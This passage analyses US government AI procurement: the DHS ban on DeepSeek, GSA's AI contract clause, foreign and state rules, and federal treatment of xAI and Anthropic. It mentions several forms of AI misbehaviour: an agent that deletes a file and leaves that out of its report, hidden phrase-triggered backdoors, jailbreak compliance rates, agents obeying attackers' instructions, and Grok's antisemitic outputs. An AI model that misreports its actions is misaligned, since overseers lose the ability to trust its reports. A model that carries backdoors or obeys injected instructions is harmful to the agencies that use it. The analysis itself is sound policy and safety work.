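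An agency that wanted an exception had to ask in writing "within 60 days of the issuance of this order" and give a "compelling justification", such as the effect on a mission-critical function. It could also propose other ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of DHS, approves or rejects each request. Until an agency had finished the removal, DHS only "encouraged" it to watch its network traffic and control the outflow of data.

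The public heard nothing for almost three months. According to The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026), DHS filed the order for public inspection on October 19 and published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on October 20. If the 60 days began on July 24, they ended on September 22, four weeks before publication. Bot Mutiny notes that DHS did not explain how to count them.

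The delay did not necessarily hurt the agencies, because DHS had sent them the order as a memo in July, but it was worse for their suppliers. For example, a small software firm that read the notice in October and realised its help-desk tool ran on a DeepSeek model would already have missed the chance to ask the agency to apply for an exception, unless its customer had warned it earlier.

### What contractors have to do

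The order reaches private suppliers through a flow-down clause in federal contracts, FAR 52.204-30, which bars contractors and subcontractors from supplying a prohibited product to the government or using one to support a federal contract. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) explains that they must check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders at least every three months. If an order might affect them, they must make a "reasonable inquiry" into their own products and suppliers. A firm could therefore miss a new order for almost three months and still meet the requirement to check.

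A DHS memo on the rewritten contracting rules places the prohibition in the same section as the TikTok ban. The TikTok ban is easier to apply because an administrator can search a phone for an app. An AI model may be a hidden part of a larger service, and the firm selling that service may have bought the part from another company.

The clause also leaves doubt about what a contractor may do in its own office. National Law Review, writing about the Acronis order, says contractors have to guess what counts as prohibited "use". For example, it is unclear whether an engineer may use a DeepSeek-based assistant to tidy a spreadsheet for a federal project if the government never receives the spreadsheet. A cautious contractor would ban the assistant, which is probably cheaper than asking a lawyer about each case.

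### DHS's reasons

DHS described DeepSeek as a privately owned foreign company whose servers are in China, where the law gives the government's cyber and intelligence services wide access to private companies' systems. Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, calls this the main worry.

The order also describes what DeepSeek might learn from government staff. Users give it personal information when they open an account, and it may also "track and digitally fingerprint users". Fingerprinting means recognising a person's device by its particular settings. Users' questions could also contain sensitive material. DHS warned that Chinese authorities could combine all this with public data to produce "actionable intelligence" on Americans or government programmes.

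These are objections to data handling and national origin. DHS also raised cybersecurity concerns, citing an analysis by the security firm NowSecure and writing that DeepSeek's iPhone app "contains multiple critical vulnerabilities". NowSecure had found, for example, that the app sent some data over the internet without encryption. DeepSeek could fix such flaws with an update, and they don't affect anyone who runs the model without the app.

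The other concern DHS raised is about the models themselves, which "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." Some older file formats can carry malicious code that runs when somebody loads the model. Buyers can avoid this by using a format that stores only numbers. A developer could also train a model to misbehave in response to a particular phrase or situation. This is much harder to find, because the model behaves normally in most tests, and it would be a matter of model safety as well as security. DHS wrote only that the models "may" have such problems, and the published quotations include no example.

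In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published stronger evidence about model safety from its tests of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique (wording a request to get past a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow an attacker's malicious instructions.

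Bot Mutiny and Woollacott don't include either result among the risks they report from the order. Citing the second would have helped DHS, because an agent that obeys an attacker endangers the agency using it, even if the model runs on an American server. It would also have given DeepSeek a specific problem to work on.

In an advisory on September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and DHS's cybersecurity agency also accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of "malicious distillation", or training their own models on huge numbers of answers taken from American ones. Bot Mutiny points out that Mullin's order does not mention the advisory, but the order came out more than six weeks earlier.

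China's government objected to the reasoning as a whole. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology.

### DeepSeek's models on American servers

The order's most far-reaching wording extends it to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase DHS did not define. It could cover only products that run or call a DeepSeek model, or anything made with a DeepSeek model's help. Woollacott reads it broadly, describing a ban on any technology built with the aid of the company's models.

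The following invented examples show how much depends on the choice.

| Product | Do users' data reach DeepSeek? | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A help-desk tool that sends questions to DeepSeek's own service | Yes | Covered | Covered |
| The same tool, running DeepSeek's weights on an American cloud | No | Covered | Covered |
| A model that an American firm made by retraining DeepSeek's weights | No | Probably covered | Covered |
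| An American model retrained on answers from a DeepSeek model | No | Unclear | Covered |
| Payroll software whose programmers used a DeepSeek coding assistant | Not from the finished product | Not covered | Covered |

There are real examples of the middle rows. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. DeepSeek has published versions of Meta's Llama that it trained on R1's answers.

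An agency that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server therefore seems to break the order on either reading, unless it has an exception. But most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service and app, so they do not apply to this use. The remaining reason is possible malware or another weakness in the model, for which DHS offered the least evidence. The Dispute Index also notes that the order covers more than the hosted services it discusses.

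A ban on every version of DeepSeek spares an agency from having to find out whether a supplier's "American-hosted" tool ever sends requests to DeepSeek's own servers, which it may be unable to do. But the agency must still find out whether a DeepSeek model had any part in making the product. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party products as a major challenge in tracking what the order covers. Suppliers may not know either if they built on a model that somebody else had retrained.

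The order could also leave an agency with a less safe model. It names DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it does not stop an agency from replacing a DeepSeek model with MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, which did badly in Arena's safety tests. Other procurement rules might prevent the purchase, but an agency could satisfy this order without testing the replacement.

Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), but the order may affect some of them indirectly. A software company that sells the same product to banks and federal agencies has a reason to remove DeepSeek for all its customers, because maintaining two versions costs money.

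### The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

In December 2025, Congress barred the DeepSeek app and any successor from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The provision requires the Director of National Intelligence to write standards for removing the app, including from systems that contractors run. Agencies can still use it for national security purposes and research if they take steps to limit the risk.

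The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in the same month, contains a separate ban for the Pentagon. Section 1532 requires the department to keep AI from DeepSeek and its backer, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, off its systems, and restricts contractors' use of such AI in Pentagon work. The section also addresses other developers with ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It applies to developers because of their ownership or location, so a good result on a misuse test would not exempt them. Congress was still working on the act for fiscal 2027 in early December 2026.

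A second defence measure could affect more developers. The Pentagon keeps a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States, called the 1260H list after the section of law that requires it. A company can be listed for ties to China's armed forces or for taking part in the Chinese government's programme to share technology between civilian and military industry. DLA Piper (2026) explains that a listing does not automatically bring sanctions but increasingly triggers limits on procurement. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has been barred, with some exceptions, from buying directly from listed companies. From June 30, 2027, the ban extends to goods and services that include something a listed company produced or developed.

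The 2027 date matters for Alibaba because many other developers build on its open-weight Qwen models. Suppose an American firm sells the Pentagon a translation tool built on Qwen. Alibaba receives nothing from the sale and may not know about it, but the tool arguably includes something Alibaba developed. In February 2026 the Pentagon was still drafting the contracting rule that would put the ban into effect.

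On February 13, 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba, the carmaker BYD and others to its list of Chinese military companies, then quickly withdrew the notice without explanation, according to the sanctions research firm Kharon. The Pentagon issued a new official list in June through the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), and Alibaba has gone to court over its listing. The phone maker Xiaomi got off a predecessor of the list in 2021 after a judge blocked its designation, while the drone maker DJI lost its challenge in 2025. The judges in those cases considered the companies' ties to the Chinese state and military, so Alibaba has no reason to bring its models' safety results to court.

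A listed company may also find it harder to argue its case in Washington. Law360's *New Chinese Lobbying Law Raises Q's For DOD Contractors* reports that a law bars the Pentagon from contracting with firms that hire lobbyists who also work for Chinese military companies. Lobbyists with defence clients therefore have a reason to turn a listed company away. The law defines lobbying broadly, and defence contractors are struggling to work out what it requires.

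The US government has been more lenient about private trade. The Commerce Department can restrict what American firms export to foreign companies by putting those companies on its Entity List. As of June 2026, it had not added DeepSeek or more than 100 other companies that officials considered security risks, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). DHS issued its order the following month. American agencies therefore may not buy DeepSeek's products, but American companies may still build on its models and sell the result to one another.

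### Two bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed banning DeepSeek at all executive agencies long before DHS acted. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act was introduced in the House in February 2025, and a Senate version, S. 765, followed later that month. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, the Senate bill would give the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to write standards for removing the DeepSeek app, or any successor developed or provided by High-Flyer or a company it owns.

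The bill has not become law, and the DHS order already goes further for civilian agencies because it covers other companies' products as well as the application named in the bill. A statute would last longer, though, because a later Secretary of Homeland Security could rescind the order without Congress.

The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would cover many more developers. The council that recommended the DeepSeek order would keep a public list of AI from countries the law treats as foreign adversaries, including China and Russia. Agencies could not buy or use anything on the list except for purposes such as research or mission-critical work. A company could get off the list by proving that no foreign adversary controls or influences it.

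This bill has not become law either, and both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first. Of the American measures, the No Adversarial AI Act sets out most clearly how a developer could escape the ban. It would also treat Moonshot's and MiniMax's models alike, despite their very different results in Arena's tests.

### What would end the bans

The 2018 Act gives DeepSeek some ways to get the order lifted. Where practicable, the council can tell a supplier what steps might lead it to withdraw a recommendation, and officials must review each order at least once a year. DeepSeek may have received such advice, but the council's recommendation is secret, so other developers cannot learn from it. That leaves the reasons in the order as the best public guide to what DeepSeek would have to change.

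DeepSeek could address several of DHS's points by repairing its iPhone app, storing American users' data in the United States and collecting much less of it. But it would still be a Chinese company that Chinese authorities could compel to cooperate, and DHS does not regard American servers as sufficient, since its order covers other companies' products that run on them. A sale to an American owner would do more to address DHS's concerns, at least for models trained after the sale.

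Nothing in DHS's reported reasoning suggests that the order would end if DeepSeek spent the money on safeguards and cut its model's compliance with jailbroken requests from 94% to 8%, the level of the American models. Proof that the weights contain no hidden malicious behaviour would be more relevant, but nobody yet has a reliable way to provide it.

DeepSeek could also sue, though a supplier seems unlikely to win. The same appeals court upheld the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* attributes that decision to a broad reading of the 2018 Act.

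The Czech ban was based on three objections from the country's cybersecurity agency: DeepSeek protected data poorly in transit and storage, it collected details that could identify users, and it was subject to Chinese law. DeepSeek could fix the first two problems by changing its service, but the third would probably remain as long as the company was within China's reach. Safeguards against misuse would not address any of these objections.

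Czech officials can use DeepSeek's open-weight models if they run them locally without connecting to DeepSeek's servers. The Czech rule therefore follows its stated reasons more closely than the American one does. But it gives DeepSeek no commercial reason to make those models safer, since a ministry that downloads one pays DeepSeek nothing.

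## Safety terms in government AI contracts

A government that buys a developer's products can write conditions into the contract, but it gives up most of its influence over how the developer builds them if it bans them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for US agencies, set conditions for AI purchases in clause 552.239-7001. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, after two drafts and seven months of argument with industry.

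### How a clause reaches a developer outside the contract

Agencies often buy AI from a contractor that has built its product on another company's model. Suppose a software firm sells an agency a tool that summarises documents by sending them to a developer's hosted model. The agency has no contract with the developer. GSA's clause requires the firm to include certain terms in its contract with the developer, the same flow-down method that applies the DeepSeek order to suppliers. If the developer breaks the terms, the agency can penalise the firm, and the firm can claim against the developer. If the developer rejects the terms, the firm has to use another model and the developer loses the sale.

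The clause also overrides a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A contractor therefore can't avoid a duty under the clause by adding an exception to its click-through terms.

Flow-down works less well with open-weight models, because a firm that downloads one has no contract through which to pass the government's terms to the developer. The firm accepts the developer's licence, but the developer promises it nothing about guardrails and may not know that the firm exists.

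GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, explains that such a change lasts until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulation. GSA's contracting officers must include the clause in new contracts but can choose whether to add it to existing ones. An agency that signed a chatbot contract in 2025 may therefore lack the new rights until it renews.

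### The budget office's memos

The clause builds on three memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies spend money.

M-25-21, a memo from April 2025, covers agencies' own use of AI. It has stricter rules for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Before such a use begins, the agency must test the system and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, and stop using it if it doesn't meet the requirements, unless a senior official grants a waiver. A veterans' hospital would need to run these tests before using a model to help decide who gets treated first, but an office wouldn't need them for help with emails. The memo sets no pass mark. Agencies test how well the system does the planned job, so the results may reveal little about how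 the model responds to a request for help with a scam.

M-25-22, from the same month, covers purchasing. It tells agencies to favour American AI, stop suppliers from training on non-public government data without consent, and avoid depending on one supplier.

M-26-04, issued in December 2025, carries out President Trump's executive order on "woke AI", which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The memo also requires agencies to obtain basic documents about a model, such as the developer's acceptable use policy and a model or system card. Developers often report safety tests in these cards, so the memo gives agencies one of their better sources of information on model safety, even though it is about political content.

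### From the March draft to the final text

GSA released the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* on March 6, 2026, soon after the government's split with Anthropic, which Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls a "very public breakup." The draft would have barred contractors from using any foreign AI, including components made or controlled by non-US entities. It cited M-25-22 for its definition of American AI, although that memo stated only a preference for American AI, not a ban on foreign AI.

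The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents companies that sell to the government, objected that almost no modern AI product could comply with the rule, because even American firms employ programmers abroad and use open-source parts from international communities. The rule would have treated France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek alike. It could also have caused trouble for Google DeepMind, which does some of its work in London.

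The March draft also gave the government a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose". Under that licence, the AI could not refuse a task because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Many safeguards are discretionary, since few laws require developers to make their models refuse anything. For example, a government security team might lawfully want a model to write malicious code to test the team's own network.

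GSA's draft ban on refusals would not have required suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer could therefore have kept refusals trained into the model, but would probably have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked the same request. The draft would have favoured safeguards inside the model over those added around it, even though developers can update filters much faster when they discover a new kind of misuse.

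On June 17, GSA published a second draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and took comments until August 3. The table compares the three versions.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI of any kind | Language models that process government data | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
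| Origin | American AI only | Preference for American models, with a check for foreign control | Foreign-control terms, with exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |
| Political content | Neutral and nonpartisan, free of "ideological dogmas" | "Unbiased AI principles" remain | "Reasonable efforts" to give accurate and objective answers |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
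| Companies bound besides the main contractor | Any company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |

The June draft dropped the broad licence (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). It also replaced the ban on foreign AI. Contractors would instead have had to "maximize" their use of American models, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The law firm PilieroMazza says the replacement also included a test of whether foreign control of a model created a risk.

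Industry's main remaining complaint was about who would be responsible for meeting the terms. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the June terms apply throughout the supply chain, including to developers outside the main contract. Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models, told GSA that developers of these models never receive government data and could not meet the terms. Palantir, which sells agencies software that runs other companies' models, by contrast called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control, and asked GSA to withdraw the entire clause (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

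Trade groups were divided in a similar way. ACT (2026), which represents app developers, wanted GSA to exempt open-weight developers that host no service, and the contractors' association PSC (2026) called the duties on those developers unworkable. The software industry group BSA wanted the clause to cover only the developers of language models and to exclude most companies that just supply a service based on one. If GSA had accepted both positions, no one would have had any duties to it for an open-weight model that a contractor ran.

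GSA settled the matter by requiring subcontractors to accept the terms only if they process, transmit or handle government data. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use "best efforts" in vetting its subcontractors. This outcome gave Nvidia most of what it wanted and Palantir less.

### Data, origin and political content

Much of the clause covers data handling, as its title, "Basic Safeguarding of Data", suggests. The March draft barred suppliers from training on government data, restricted where they could store it and required them to delete it when the contract ended. GSA later added protection for "government usage context", meaning records generated by an agency's use of the AI that show how the agency works. For example, a log might show that an office suddenly sent thousands of questions about one port, which could reveal an investigation even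 if nobody read the questions.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that cloud hosts and support firms may see government data only as far as the contract requires. Contractors have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to Wiley.

GSA kept requirements about ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control that are separate from its general supply-chain rules. The supply-chain rules let contracting officers remove a product or end a contract over foreign ownership or influence if they can't reduce the risk, according to GSA's *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026).

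The political terms shrank the most between the March draft and the final clause. The draft forbade suppliers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to avoid. The final clause calls for reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective, and requires the model to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

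The final version keeps some of the earlier language. Agencies can still ask how a developer tests for compliance with the "unbiased AI principles", and can test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, also a digital rights group, thought an official could still use the terms to put political pressure on a vendor, but considered the final version much less open to abuse than the drafts.

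### The safety terms

A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. It must do the same for a change that increases bias or makes the model less truthful or less capable. In the March draft, the contractor also had to explain the purpose of the change, how it had evaluated the model, and what new problems it had found.

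This is more than most company buyers get. But the agency may learn of the change only after its staff have used the weaker model for some time. The March draft counted the seven days from when the contractor identified the problem. A developer might update its model on June 1 and discover on July 15 that the new version obeys hidden instructions twice as often. If contracting officers count the same way now, it could wait until July 22 to report the problem, and if it never ran the test, it would have nothing to report.

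The duty also concerns changes in a model's safety, whatever level it started from, so a developer with a weak safety record can satisfy this term if its models don't become less safe. For example, if an update raises a model's rate of compliance with dangerous requests from 2% to 6%, its supplier may have to notify the government. If another model complies with 40% both before and after an update, its supplier has nothing to report, although that model is far more dangerous.

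The government's right to test could fill that gap. Agencies may run automated assessments of a model's safety, bias and truthfulness. Under the March draft, the government could test the system at any time, in the form its staff used, with tests it designed. The contractor had to provide the necessary interfaces but had no right to see the questions or methods. Pullin and colleagues found that the June draft kept the government's power to test without notice.

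The clause allows for good safety tests because developers can't train on the questions, and an agency that tests its own version of the product also tests any filters around the model. However, the clause doesn't require agencies to test, and if none do, the government is no more likely to notice a weakness than before. The clause also sets no maximum rate of harmful answers, and "safety" could mean resistance to prompt injection in one agency and polite language in another.

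When a supplier replaces its model, an agency could use this right to run the same dangerous requests on the old and new versions and compare the results before it switches. The March draft asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer both versions side by side for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, reports that the final clause also combines access to the new model with tests by the buyer, and recommends that private companies copy this when they renew their contracts.

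The March draft also had a term that could help catch agents that cheat. It required any system that reasons in steps or acts as an agent to provide a summary of those steps, the data it retrieved and the reasons for choosing one model over another. In August the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected to the disclosures in the June draft on the grounds that contractors could not always compel a developer to provide so much detail. Such a record would be most useful if ordinary software logged each action, because an agent that deletes a colleague's file and leaves this out of its report could also leave it out of its summary.

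### Suspension and its price

The government can suspend use of a model at any time. In both drafts, a suspension lasted until the supplier had dealt with "performance issues" to the government's satisfaction, but GSA removed this condition from the final text. Agencies therefore no longer have to point to a defect, and they can continue a suspension even after the developer has fixed the problem. In this respect, the drafts gave developers a better reason to fix an unsafe model than the final clause does, provided that the agency had suspended it for being unsafe.

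A suspension can quickly reduce a developer's revenue if the agency pays for each use, but it has much less effect if the agency has already paid for the year. Some early federal contracts brought in almost nothing. In August 2025, OpenAI offered agencies a year of its business version of ChatGPT for $1 per agency. OpenAI presumably hoped agencies would pay full prices later, so suspending such a contract would threaten future sales more than current revenue.

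If the government ends a contract because the supplier broke its terms, the supplier may have to pay towards the cost of removing the system. GSA capped this payment at 25% of the affected order, so a supplier with a $2 million order would owe at most $500,000. The March draft imposed these costs only if the supplier had violated the unbiased AI principles, so dangerously weak safeguards alone would not have made a supplier liable.

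The GSA draft terms that Will and Wiley describe do not require a contractor to have a minimum score on a misuse test to win an order, or to choose a developer that has published a safety framework or disclosed its past incidents. The March draft used the legal definition of an information security incident, which fits a break-in or leaked data but not a chatbot that gives a stranger advice on poisons. Agencies could request system cards and lists of known limitations, but a poor result in one would not have disqualified the model.

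A contracting officer could still require a minimum safety score in a particular order, and could use GSA's clause to check the score during the contract. But each agency would have to choose its own test and defend the threshold to unsuccessful bidders.

### Why open weights are not open enough

GSA distinguishes fully open models, which come with their architecture, weights, code, and the data used to train and test them, from open-weight models, which come with their weights but without the corresponding training code and data. Main contractors don't have to pass the terms on foreign control down to suppliers of fully open models, or of other components that count as open-source software. This exception doesn't cover open-weight models.

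GSA's definition of a fully open model suggests a reason, since it requires that the material be "publicly available for inspection". Outsiders who have the training data and code can look for poisoned examples and, with enough computing power, repeat the training, but they can't reliably rule out hidden misbehaviour from the weights alone. An agency that can't inspect how the model was made may instead want to know who made it and which government could put pressure on them.

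The distinction matters commercially because nearly all the well-known Chinese models are open-weight at most. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish their models' weights but not their training data, as Meta has done with Llama. Fully open models, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, are much rarer. A developer could qualify for the exception by publishing its data, but this might expose it to copyright claims and would help its competitors.

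A fully open model can still be unsafe. A developer could publish all of its training data and release a model that explains how to commit fraud. The exception removes an objection to where a model comes from, because inspection can partly replace trust, but it gives the developer no reason to add safeguards.

Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This makes sense for data handling but works poorly for model safety, because the developer decides how the model responds to dangerous requests. When a contractor runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it must notify the government of weaker guardrails, but the company that trained the model has no obligations.

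The contractor can add filters or choose another model, so the clause may still put some indirect pressure on open-weight developers, though they earn little or nothing from contractors' use of their models. According to Will's account, White House officials said in August that, for now, the government would review only closed models for security risks. An open-weight model can therefore reach an agency without its developer agreeing to any government safety test.

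### What European, British and Californian buyers require

Public buyers in the European Union can use model contract clauses that a group of procurement specialists developed with the European Commission's support. The group updated the clauses in March 2025 to match the EU's AI Act. They come in a full version for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who receives welfare benefits, and a lighter version for other systems. Both are voluntary, and buyers can change them.

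The full version goes further on testing than GSA's clause. The supplier must test before delivery that the system meets the contract and that the measures against risk work, both in intended use and in misuse the supplier could reasonably foresee. The buyer can ask for tests in its own environment. An annex records the required accuracy and how to measure it.

A city that bought a benefits assistant under these terms could reject it for failing the agreed test. The city could also add a limit on how often the assistant may follow hidden instructions in an applicant's letter, but the parties would have to choose that limit themselves. Because the test covers only the assistant's job, a supplier could pass by adding filters to a model that would readily help with fraud elsewhere. The filters would protect the city without making the model itself safer.

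British guidance is less demanding. The government's AI Playbook of February 2025 advises departments to involve purchasing staff early, test AI tools and keep monitoring them in use. A separate procurement notice suggests questions about bidders' use of AI. Departments can turn this advice into contract terms, but neither document sets a minimum safety score for the models they buy. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, but ministers have not made good results a general condition of sale.

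California requires bidders to disclose any generative AI in what they offer the state and to describe it in a standard factsheet. State officials then assess the risk of the planned use. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to recommend new certifications for AI vendors, in which companies would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. These explanations would not show how often the safeguards fail.

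| Buyer | Safety testing | Binding on the purchase? |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies, high-impact uses | Agency tests the system before use | Yes, unless an official grants a waiver |
| US agencies, GSA clause | Government may test during the contract | The right is binding, but no agency has to use it |
| EU public bodies, full model clauses | Supplier tests before delivery | Only if the buyer adopts the clauses |
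| UK departments | Guidance recommends testing | No |
| California | Vendor discloses AI, state assesses the risk | Disclosure is, a test score is not |

European buyers could also use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily to show how they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models commit to writing a safety framework, evaluating their models for severe risks and reporting serious incidents. The EU model clauses came out four months before the code and do not make signing it a condition of purchase. The British guidance and California's disclosure rules don't require a signature either.

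Signing the code is only a rough guide to a developer's safety record. Mistral signed the whole code in 2025 but had the lowest score of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index a year later. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and, like Mistral, received an F. Meta refused to sign but scored higher than both. A city that accepted only full signatories would therefore have excluded Meta but not Mistral.

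EU procurement law also limits the safety terms that buyers can set. Buyers must link their criteria to the product or service they are buying, and cannot require a bidder to adopt a general company policy. A city could more easily defend a maximum failure rate for the assistant it is buying than a requirement that the developer sign a code covering all its most capable models.

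## How US agencies treated xAI and Anthropic

xAI and Anthropic are both American, so national origin can't explain how US agencies treated them. Their safety records differ widely. Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, while xAI failed. A year earlier, the institute had given Anthropic a C+ and xAI a D. An agency that chose suppliers by their safety records would have preferred Anthropic.

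The Pentagon at first treated xAI and Anthropic alike. On July 14, 2025, it announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). A little over a year later, it was giving its staff access to xAI's Grok and moving its classified work off Anthropic's Claude.

### Grok's posts and the first federal deals

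In early July 2025, xAI changed the standing instructions for Grok's replies on X, Musk's social network. One new line told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8 Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok's written replies. On July 12 it apologised and said that an update, which was live for about 16 hours, had made Grok repeat extremist views from users' posts.

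The Pentagon announced xAI's award two days after the apology. Officials had probably chosen the company before the posts appeared, but they still went ahead. The Pentagon told reporters that several leading models had produced questionable output, and that the risks did not justify excluding xAI from projects that were still prototypes. This reasoning is reasonable for a prototype, which officials can test and drop, but weaker for a tool in daily use.

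GSA hesitated for longer. In early August it added OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to its list of approved suppliers, but not xAI. WIRED reported that GSA had planned to include xAI, and that employees who worked on the deal thought GSA dropped xAI because of the antisemitic posts. If they were right, xAI briefly lost government business because of harmful outputs. Later that month, according to WIRED, a senior GSA official emailed staff that the White House wanted Grok back on the list "ASAP". On September 25 GSA announced that agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents each until March 2027.

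### What critics asked for and what GSA's testers found

In August 2025, more than 30 advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, asked the White House budget office to bar Grok from federal use. They cited its antisemitic and false statements, and argued that it failed the administration's own requirement that models be truthful and ideologically neutral. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask about these statements and whether Musk had gained an unfair advantage from working in the government.

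In early 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, the groups again asked the budget office to ban it, but the office did not impose a ban. Warren also questioned the decision to let Grok into classified systems.

Some officials had similar doubts. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that GSA staff considered Grok too ready to agree with its user and too easy to corrupt with faulty or biased data. After testing Grok 4, they concluded that it did not meet the safety standard they expected for general use on USAi, GSA's shared platform for trying out models. GSA's head took concerns about Grok to the White House.

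The GSA test is the clearest known case of a federal agency judging Grok by its behavior. The test may have kept Grok off USAi, but agencies could still buy the model under the September deal, and the result did not bind the Pentagon. In the same week as the Journal's report, the Pentagon agreed to use Grok in classified systems. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demand to be allowed to use the model for all lawful purposes.

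### Grok's place in the military

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal for commercial AI models, in December 2025. It serves about 3 million military and civilian workers, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Google's Gemini came first, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT both arrived on August 31, 2026. Since ChatGPT took as long as Grok, the wait probably had little to do with Grok's safety record.

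Both models cleared Impact Level 5, which Vincent describes as the highest authorisation for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The clearance concerns the security of the environment a model runs in, so a sycophantic model could pass if its servers were well protected.

By then the military had used a government version of Grok in war. In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a sworn statement that this version had "enabled" US forces to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, according to *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026). He also listed uses in planning, logistics and personnel management.

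The administration submitted Stanley's statement in a pollution lawsuit over an xAI data centre, where it argued that the military needed the site, so it had a reason to stress Grok's importance. Stanley's figures measure how fast US forces attacked, but they don't show how often the model was wrong or whether officers caught its mistakes.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic had a longer history with the national security agencies, which had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025, and gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Both sides agreed on these facts, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

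Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed, for example, the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, including at the time the Pentagon granted the clearance.

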